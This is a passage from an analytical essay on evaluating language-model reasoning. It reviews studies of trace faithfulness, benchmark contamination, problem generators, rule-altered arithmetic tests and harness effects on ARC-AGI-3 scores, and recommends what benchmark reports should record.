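All of this assumes that the written steps affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this assumption in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, it had either ignored the corrupted step (a bypass) or noticed and fixed the error (self-correction). If it followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer, the error had propagated.

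The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Benchmark | Accuracy without tampering | Errors that propagated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had corrupted numbers in GSM8K and statements in the other two, so they repeated the test with the error types swapped. Corrupted statements propagated 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, while corrupted numbers propagated 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Task difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of error.

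Jia and Mu conclude that the trace is largely decorative on easy problems and constrains the answer on hard ones. The finding on hard problems is encouraging for anyone who wants to read traces from enlarged problems, which are hard. The conclusion about easy problems is less certain. A student who finds a wrong number in a half-finished solution and uses the right one from the question, without saying so, has not shown that written working is useless. Likewise, the experiment shows only that the model didn't depend on the particular step with the wrong number.

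Jia and Mu's study also shows that trace labels can be unreliable. When they had a language model sort the harmless cases into bypass and self-correction, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of the grading prompt. Two human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly but often disagreed with the original labels. The number of wrong answers didn't depend on the prompt, so Jia and Mu base their main conclusion on that count. OMEGA's split between calculation and conjecture may be similarly sensitive to wording.

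The three models in the study were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained in reasoning, let fewer errors propagate, so large reasoning models may behave differently. The experiment also tests only whether the text a model writes affects its answer. A model could calculate internally by one method, write down another, and still be affected by changes to what it wrote.

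#### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

A sound trace can also end in the wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models chains of logical operations, with the rules for each operation set out in a table. Some operations were familiar, such as AND, and others had invented names. ZENT, for example, was another name for XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

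With chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 problems. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one gave the right answer, but the model then gave the opposite as its final answer. When the researchers showed it each chain in a new conversation and asked what the last step produced, it answered correctly every time. A tester who saw only the final answers would have counted 31 failures of reasoning. The model made almost no errors with chains of eight, so the effect is oddly specific and other models may not share it.

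Rao and colleagues also found evidence of the method in the length of the responses. With chains of five, GPT-4o scored 99.5% on both the familiar and the renamed operations, but it used an average of 141 tokens on the familiar ones and 343 on the renamed ones. XOR and ZENT are the same operation, but XOR took an average of 187 tokens and ZENT took 357, so the change of name almost doubled the amount of written work.

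The researchers interpret very short responses as retrieval. GPT-4o answered chains of ANDs and ORs with a single token. That could be retrieval, but a chain of ANDs is true only if every input is true, so a solver can see the answer without working through the chain. Response length can show that a model treated two problems differently, but not what it did. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are also old models by now.

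### Recorded experiments

When a model has to act to get information, a tester can log its actions instead of relying on the model's own account of its method. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial gene networks in which genes influence one another and affect three measurable traits of an imaginary organism. The model can block or boost genes and see how the traits respond. It then has to predict the three traits when two genes change at once.

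The networks grow from 20 genes to 1,280, but the model always makes two predictions of three numbers each. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within 0.10 of the true value. According to a November 2026 note, faults in the original software affected some results and comparisons, so the figures here may change.

The logs revealed large differences between models with similar scores:

| Network | Model | Genes tested | Accuracy |
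| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 640 genes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 526 | 92.6% |
| 640 genes | DeepSeek V3.1 | 16 | 91.7% |
| 1,280 genes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 780 | 98.3% |
| 1,280 genes | DeepSeek V3.1 | About 18 | 81.7% |

A program that always predicts the normal value of 0.5 scores 66.7%, because changing two genes usually moves only one of the three traits, so these accuracies are less impressive than they look. Each accuracy is also calculated from only about 60 predicted numbers. At 640 genes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got four of 54 wrong and DeepSeek V3.1 five of 60, which is too little data to show that they were equally good.

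The difference in method is much clearer. At 1,280 genes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran about 220 experiments but tested about 780 genes, so it must have changed several genes at a time. DeepSeek V3.1 ran about 30 experiments at every size. At 640 genes, it tested 16. If it had chosen them at random, the chance that they included both genes in a given question would have been about one in 1,700. It may have looked at each question first and then tested the genes named in it. Gogleva and colleagues advised models to save part of their budget for the prediction stage, which suggests that models could run experiments after seeing the questions. The order of the log entries would show whether DeepSeek did this.

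LUCA doesn't force a change of method, however. The number of experiments a model may run grows with the network, from 31 at 20 genes to 1,471 at 1,280, so a model can still test every gene once. A tester could make that approach fail by keeping the limit at 31 experiments as the network grows.

A model's actions don't reveal how it interprets what it finds. In another version of the task, one gene or external signal is stuck, and the model has to name the fault before trying to repair the organism. On networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the faulty traits every time but scored 55% for identifying the fault. In one easier case, it named gene G012 as the fault and blocked it. The repair worked, although the real fault was in G018.

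In eight of the networks, the real cause was a signal that was always on. A model could check for this by switching the signal on and seeing whether anything changed. According to the log, the models ran this test in 36 of 56 sessions, but a model received credit for its diagnosis in only one session, and that was half credit. Most of them had the deciding evidence but did not use it correctly.

### When reusing a method counts as reasoning

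Suppose all this evidence indicates that a model solved the letter-counting problem by subtraction. Counting everything and subtracting what doesn't fit is a standard technique, so the model probably selected a method it had seen in training. Some researchers would call that pattern matching rather than reasoning. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize in GSM-Symbolic that models copy reasoning steps from their training data.

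Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, reply that people reason in much the same way. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with two endings to choose from. In one scene, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The better answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often missed this. People chose the better ending 71% of the time overall. A second group of people got another try at the questions they had missed and tended to repeat their errors, so carelessness doesn't fully explain them.

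The types of scene that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too. The researchers then looked for neurons (small units of the network) that respond to the particular objects in a scene, and for others that respond to its underlying structure. Disturbing the object neurons made the models' behaviour less like people's than disturbing the structure neurons did. Studdiford and Lupyan take this as evidence that the shared behaviour comes from pattern matching that depends on content.

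This is good evidence about why those models resemble people, but weaker evidence about how people think, since nobody could run the same experiment on the participants. The most accurate models also resembled people less. The model that matched people best has 12 billion parameters and chose the better ending 61% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2. So the study may explain the mistakes that models and people share better than it explains success. Choosing between two story endings also doesn't require anyone to drop a method that has stopped working.

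Part of the disagreement is about facts, and experiments can address it. The rest depends on what people mean by "reasoning".

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Models choose a method by the wording of a problem | A model picks the right method when the wording points to the wrong one |
| Models use only methods from their training data | A model whose training data is fully known works out a method that is absent from it |
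| People choose methods more flexibly than models do | People who have practised a method as much as the models drop it no more readily |
| Recombining known methods is not reasoning | Nothing, because this is a definition |

The renamed XOR problems show that a model can apply a rule with an unfamiliar name, at least when the rule is in the prompt. The swapped knights and knaves problems show that a familiar name can override a rule in the prompt. Models therefore seem to depend on wording more in some tasks than in others.

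The second claim is much harder to test, because a tester would need to search all of a model's training data for a method that could appear in many forms. OMEGA's training experiments control only the last part of that data. A rare method might also be present in pieces, and whether combining them counts as working out a new method is again a question of definition.

Someone who defines reasoning as inventing methods with no known parts can consistently say that models don't reason. That definition also implies that a student who solves the letter-counting problem by subtraction isn't reasoning, because the student already knew how to subtract, count arrangements and look for exceptions.

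## How a test stops being out of distribution

If someone publishes the subtraction solution to the letter-counting problem and it enters a model's training data, changing n no longer tests whether the model can give up case analysis and look for something better, because subtraction has become one of its familiar methods. This is true even if the tester chooses a size nobody has written about, such as n = 487, and the model hasn't seen the answer.

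### Items, templates and methods

How much fresh numbers help depends on what the training data contains.

| In the training data | Example | Effect of fresh numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test item | The problem at n = 500, with its answer, 998 | The remembered answer is usually wrong |
| Other items from the same template | The problem at hundreds of other sizes | Remembered answers are usually wrong, but the model may have learned the pattern |
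| The method | A lesson on counting everything and subtracting the exceptions | None |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses school mathematics to illustrate the effect of practice. After seeing only three problems of one kind, a model may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by habit.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for this kind of practice in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched for "semantic duplicates", differently worded problems that teach a model enough to solve a test problem. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the contest site CodeForces. Standard filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than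 6.5% of the duplicates.

A language model judged which pairs were duplicates, and its errors matter more for CodeForces than for MBPP. If it wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, checking 100 pairs for a problem would produce at least one false duplicate 63% of the time. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far too many for errors to explain.

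Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the half left out of training rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on texts that only resembled the puzzles made little difference. The training answers included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, so the model may have learned methods for solving the puzzles as well as their layout.

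The gains varied by benchmark. Reworded versions of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles barely helped, and one set lowered accuracy. Practice on MBPP also raised accuracy on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which suggests the model had learned something more general. Practice on MuSR produced no gain on a related benchmark, but the model scored near chance there from the start, so this is weak evidence that the practice didn't transfer.

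### The BeyondBench estimate

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BEYONDBENCH*, generate problems by program for 44 tasks, from simple sums to Sudoku. They estimate the probability that at least one test problem appears in the training data as

1 − exp(−nN/M)

where n is the number of test problems, N is the number of training samples and M is the number of possible problems. The formula treats each training sample as a random draw from all M problems, with every problem equally likely. One sample then misses the whole test with probability 1 − n/M, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − n/M)^N. When n/M is small, this is very close to exp(−nN/M).

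Suppose a test has n = 1,000 problems drawn from M = 10^15 possible ones, and the training data contains N = 10^12 of those possible problems. Then nN equals M, and the probability that at least one test problem appeared in training is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The values of n and M are the limits that Srivastava and colleagues give for their benchmark, which has up to 1,000 test problems per variation and more than 10^15 possible problems per task. Their claim that the risk is below one in 1,000 applies to a single problem, not to a whole test.

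However, 63% is only the chance that at least one problem leaked. The expected number of leaked problems is about one in 1,000, which could raise a score by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Setting N at 10^12 is also far too high, because it assumes that every training sample is a problem of this kind.

Problems don't appear evenly in training text, either. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that digits in a 22-terabyte public training collection closely follow Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. If both numbers in a two-number problem follow this law independently, problems in which both begin with 1 are about seven times as common as they would be under even sampling, and problems in which both begin with 9 are about a sixth as common. In the example above, the chance of a leak would be 99.9% for a test made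 up only of the common problems and 16% for one made up only of the rare problems.

Srivastava and colleagues recognise this and give a more general formula, 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance that one training sample matches any of the test problems. They add that q is usually larger than n/M in practice, which is true of a benchmark that people have copied across the web. But a test drawn evenly from all possible problems includes rare problems as well as common ones, so its q is exactly n/M on average, however uneven the training text is. q is likely to be larger when the tester has the same preferences as the people who wrote the text, and chooses n = 10 or n = 100 because they are convenient.

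The protection also has a gap, because Srivastava and colleagues used the random seed 42 for all their experiments. A seed is the starting number that determines a program's random choices, so anyone who runs the same version of the code with the same seed and settings gets the same problems. The test is as fixed as a published list until a tester changes the seed.

The formula gives a much worse result for methods. Suppose the training data holds a billion documents and one in a million explains a particular method. Then qN is 1,000, and the model was almost certainly trained on the method. Several tasks in BeyondBench's hardest group, such as the Tower of Hanoi and Sudoku, have well-known methods, and a larger M doesn't make those methods less likely to be in the training data.

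### What secret training data leaves open

The makers of the leading commercial models keep most of their training data secret. A tester can show that a problem differs from published examples but cannot check it against all the training data, so for these models it is an assumption that the problem is out of distribution.

Contamination is easy to miss even when the data are open. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The developers had reported scores on that benchmark and have since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since outsiders could make this check only because the developers had released the data.

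Controlled fine-tuning, as in OMEGA, can show how a known amount of training affects one model, but not what a commercial model has already been trained on.

A private test set keeps the questions off the web, which protects against memorized answers. The method can still be in the training data, though, and anyone who tests a commercial model through its maker's service has to send the maker the questions. If the tester publishes sample problems, developers can generate similar ones to train their models on.

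A problem written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data, provided the maker reports the date correctly. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) extends this idea to a generator of linear programming problems, which ask for the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. It claims that problems from seeds chosen after a model's training cutoff can't have appeared in the model's training data. This claim seems too strong if the generator was already public, because a developer could have trained on problems from many seeds that happened to include the ones chosen later. Even if the problems are new, they can be solved with the standard method for linear programming, which dates from the 1940s.

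Testers can also try to alter problems so that they require a new method. *AlgoBench* (2026) applies ten rules to known programming problems and keeps a variant only if the original solution fails on it. Each of the 598 resulting problems is linked to its source, so a tester can measure how often a model reuses the old solution. *AlgoBench* found such reuse among the seven models it tested. These variants are much better suited to testing whether a model can change method than problems with only new numbers, though a developer could apply the same ten rules to produce training problems.

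### Public generators as training material

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released more than 100 problem generators with adjustable difficulty, covering subjects such as algebra, logic and games. They offer the same generators for testing models and for reinforcement learning. They say the generators remove concerns about memorization because no two problems are identical. A model therefore can't rely on remembered answers, but one that has solved thousands of problems from one generator has practised the template and probably the method.

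Their own experiments show how much such practice can help. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

| Practice | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Mathematical tasks | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Mathematical tasks | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Practice on one kind of problem improved the model's results on others, so the training taught it more than how to recognise templates. But a second small model gained only 1.1 points on MATH, so the benefit varies. Stojanovski and colleagues also suggest that practice can create new abilities, because accuracy on a held-out game rose from zero to 3.3%. That is fewer than two of the 50 test problems, too few to support the claim.

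In another experiment, the model practised spelling words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving on to longer ones as it improved. This is a good way to teach, but a tester who later uses longer words to take a model beyond its training may pick lengths that the training already covered.

Other developers have built generators for training. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 of them and uses sorting to explain their purpose. A program can sort a list more reliably than a language model, but the aim is for the model to learn the steps. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a released model that was trained on many such environments at once, using software that its developers have made public. Outsiders can't tell from this whether any particular commercial model has been trained on Reasoning Gym, so I think a tester who uses a public generator should assume that current models may have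 been trained on its templates.

### Changing the rules of arithmetic

In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) tried to stop prior knowledge from helping by altering the rules, much as Wu and colleagues did with base 9. They applied nine kinds of rule change to calculations from GSM8K. The table shows four of these changes applied to 123 + 10, which is normally 133.

| New rule | Working | Answer |
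| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 5 to every result | 133 + 5 | 138 |
| "+" means multiply | 123 × 10 | 1,230 |
| Reverse the digits of each number and of the result | 321 + 1 = 322 | 223 |
| Swap the digits 1 and 2 in each number and in the result | 213 + 20 = 233 | 133 |

In one version of the test, the model sees only worked examples and has to infer the rule. In the other, the prompt states the rule, which separates failing to find a rule from failing to apply it. O'Brien and colleagues generated five test sets of 405 problems from different seeds. GPT-5 had these average scores:

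| Worked examples | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.8% | 83.7% |
| 512 | 87.2% | 96.4% |

A prompt with no examples and no stated rule doesn't show what has changed. The model still scores almost 20% because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the problems, as in the last row of the first table. If 19.8% is the guess rate, a score of 87.2% means GPT-5 worked out about 84% of the problems.

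Training in ordinary mathematics seemed to make the new rules harder to apply. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the new rules. O'Brien and colleagues also separated wrong answers that match ordinary arithmetic from other mistakes, a difference that an accuracy score alone doesn't show. As Qwen2.5 72B saw more examples, it generally gave fewer wrong answers that matched ordinary arithmetic but made more mistakes in attempting the new rule.

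Prior knowledge still helps with many of the problems. A solver who has to add 5 to every result must first do the ordinary sum, so the familiar method needs only one more step. The examples may also fit more than one rule, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people. One of their sample prompts swaps the digits 1 and 7 and gives 10 × 3 = 210, but the answer should be 270 after the same swap in the result. This may be a slip in an illustration, but the same error in a real test item would be misleading.

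To see whether training could defeat the benchmark, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on all nine kinds of rule. On new test problems, its accuracy rose by 55.1 points when the rule was to negate the result but fell by 21.4 points when the rule was to swap digits. They conclude that the model mostly memorized superficial patterns. This is encouraging for the benchmark, but each training run took only about half an hour, and all the training data came from one seed. A large developer could train a model far more, and there are only nine kinds of rule to learn. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may already infer the rules more easily.

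### One model with two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model through a game or another long task. The harness shows the model the current state, carries out its chosen action and controls how much of the earlier conversation it can see. It can make a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

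In September 2026, the benchmark's organisers tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, an OpenAI feature that condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
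| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, and the gap between the harnesses is 45 points instead of 37 when both use high effort. With the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into the notes the harness kept.

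OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's private reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI stood to benefit from the result, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra agrees with it.

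The same model produced both of Astra's scores, so the difference between them is not progress over time. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is also misleading because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter. TNW admits its own early coverage made the same comparison.

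ARC Prize's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of preserving the reasoning from that of compaction, because the Provider Adapter uses both. It doesn't show how other companies' models would do with their own context management, or whether Astra had practised on similar games. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person can.

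A harness that discards reasoning between requests could be especially damaging to a test of whether models can change method. A model might discover that its familiar method fails, then start the next request with the same method because that reasoning is gone.

### What a benchmark report should record

Small gaps in a report can make a result hard to interpret later. The main text of BeyondBench reports that the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most randomness from their output, but an appendix gives 0.1. The abstract gives GPT-5's loss on the hardest tasks without tools as 16.81%, but the detailed results show that this is the average across all three difficulty groups and that the loss on the hardest group was 21.5 points.

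ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between results from the two harnesses. A report on the letter-counting test would need a similar label and several other details:

| Record | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Parameter ranges | Three letters, n − 1 copies of each, n = 9 and n = 500; answer is the last three digits |
| Tools | No code execution or web search |
| Budget | 128,000 tokens, one attempt, reasoning retained throughout |
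| Release date | When the problem, its method and the generator each became public; when the test ran and on which model version |
| Retirement rule | Stop treating the problem as a forced-change item for models trained after its method became public |

A reader can use the parameter ranges and budget to recalculate whether the familiar method could have finished, and the dates to compare the test with a model's training cutoff. Another tester can reproduce the items from the generator's code and seeds. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same subject, on which the model scores well above chance. If only the target score rises, the model may have learned more about the benchmark than about the subject.

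The tester should set the retirement rule before seeing any scores, because a test that gives interesting results is tempting to keep. The tester can still use a retired problem to check whether a model picks a suitable method and carries it out correctly. Sun and colleagues published the letter-counting problem in 2025, so under the rule in the table it is already retired for models with later training data.
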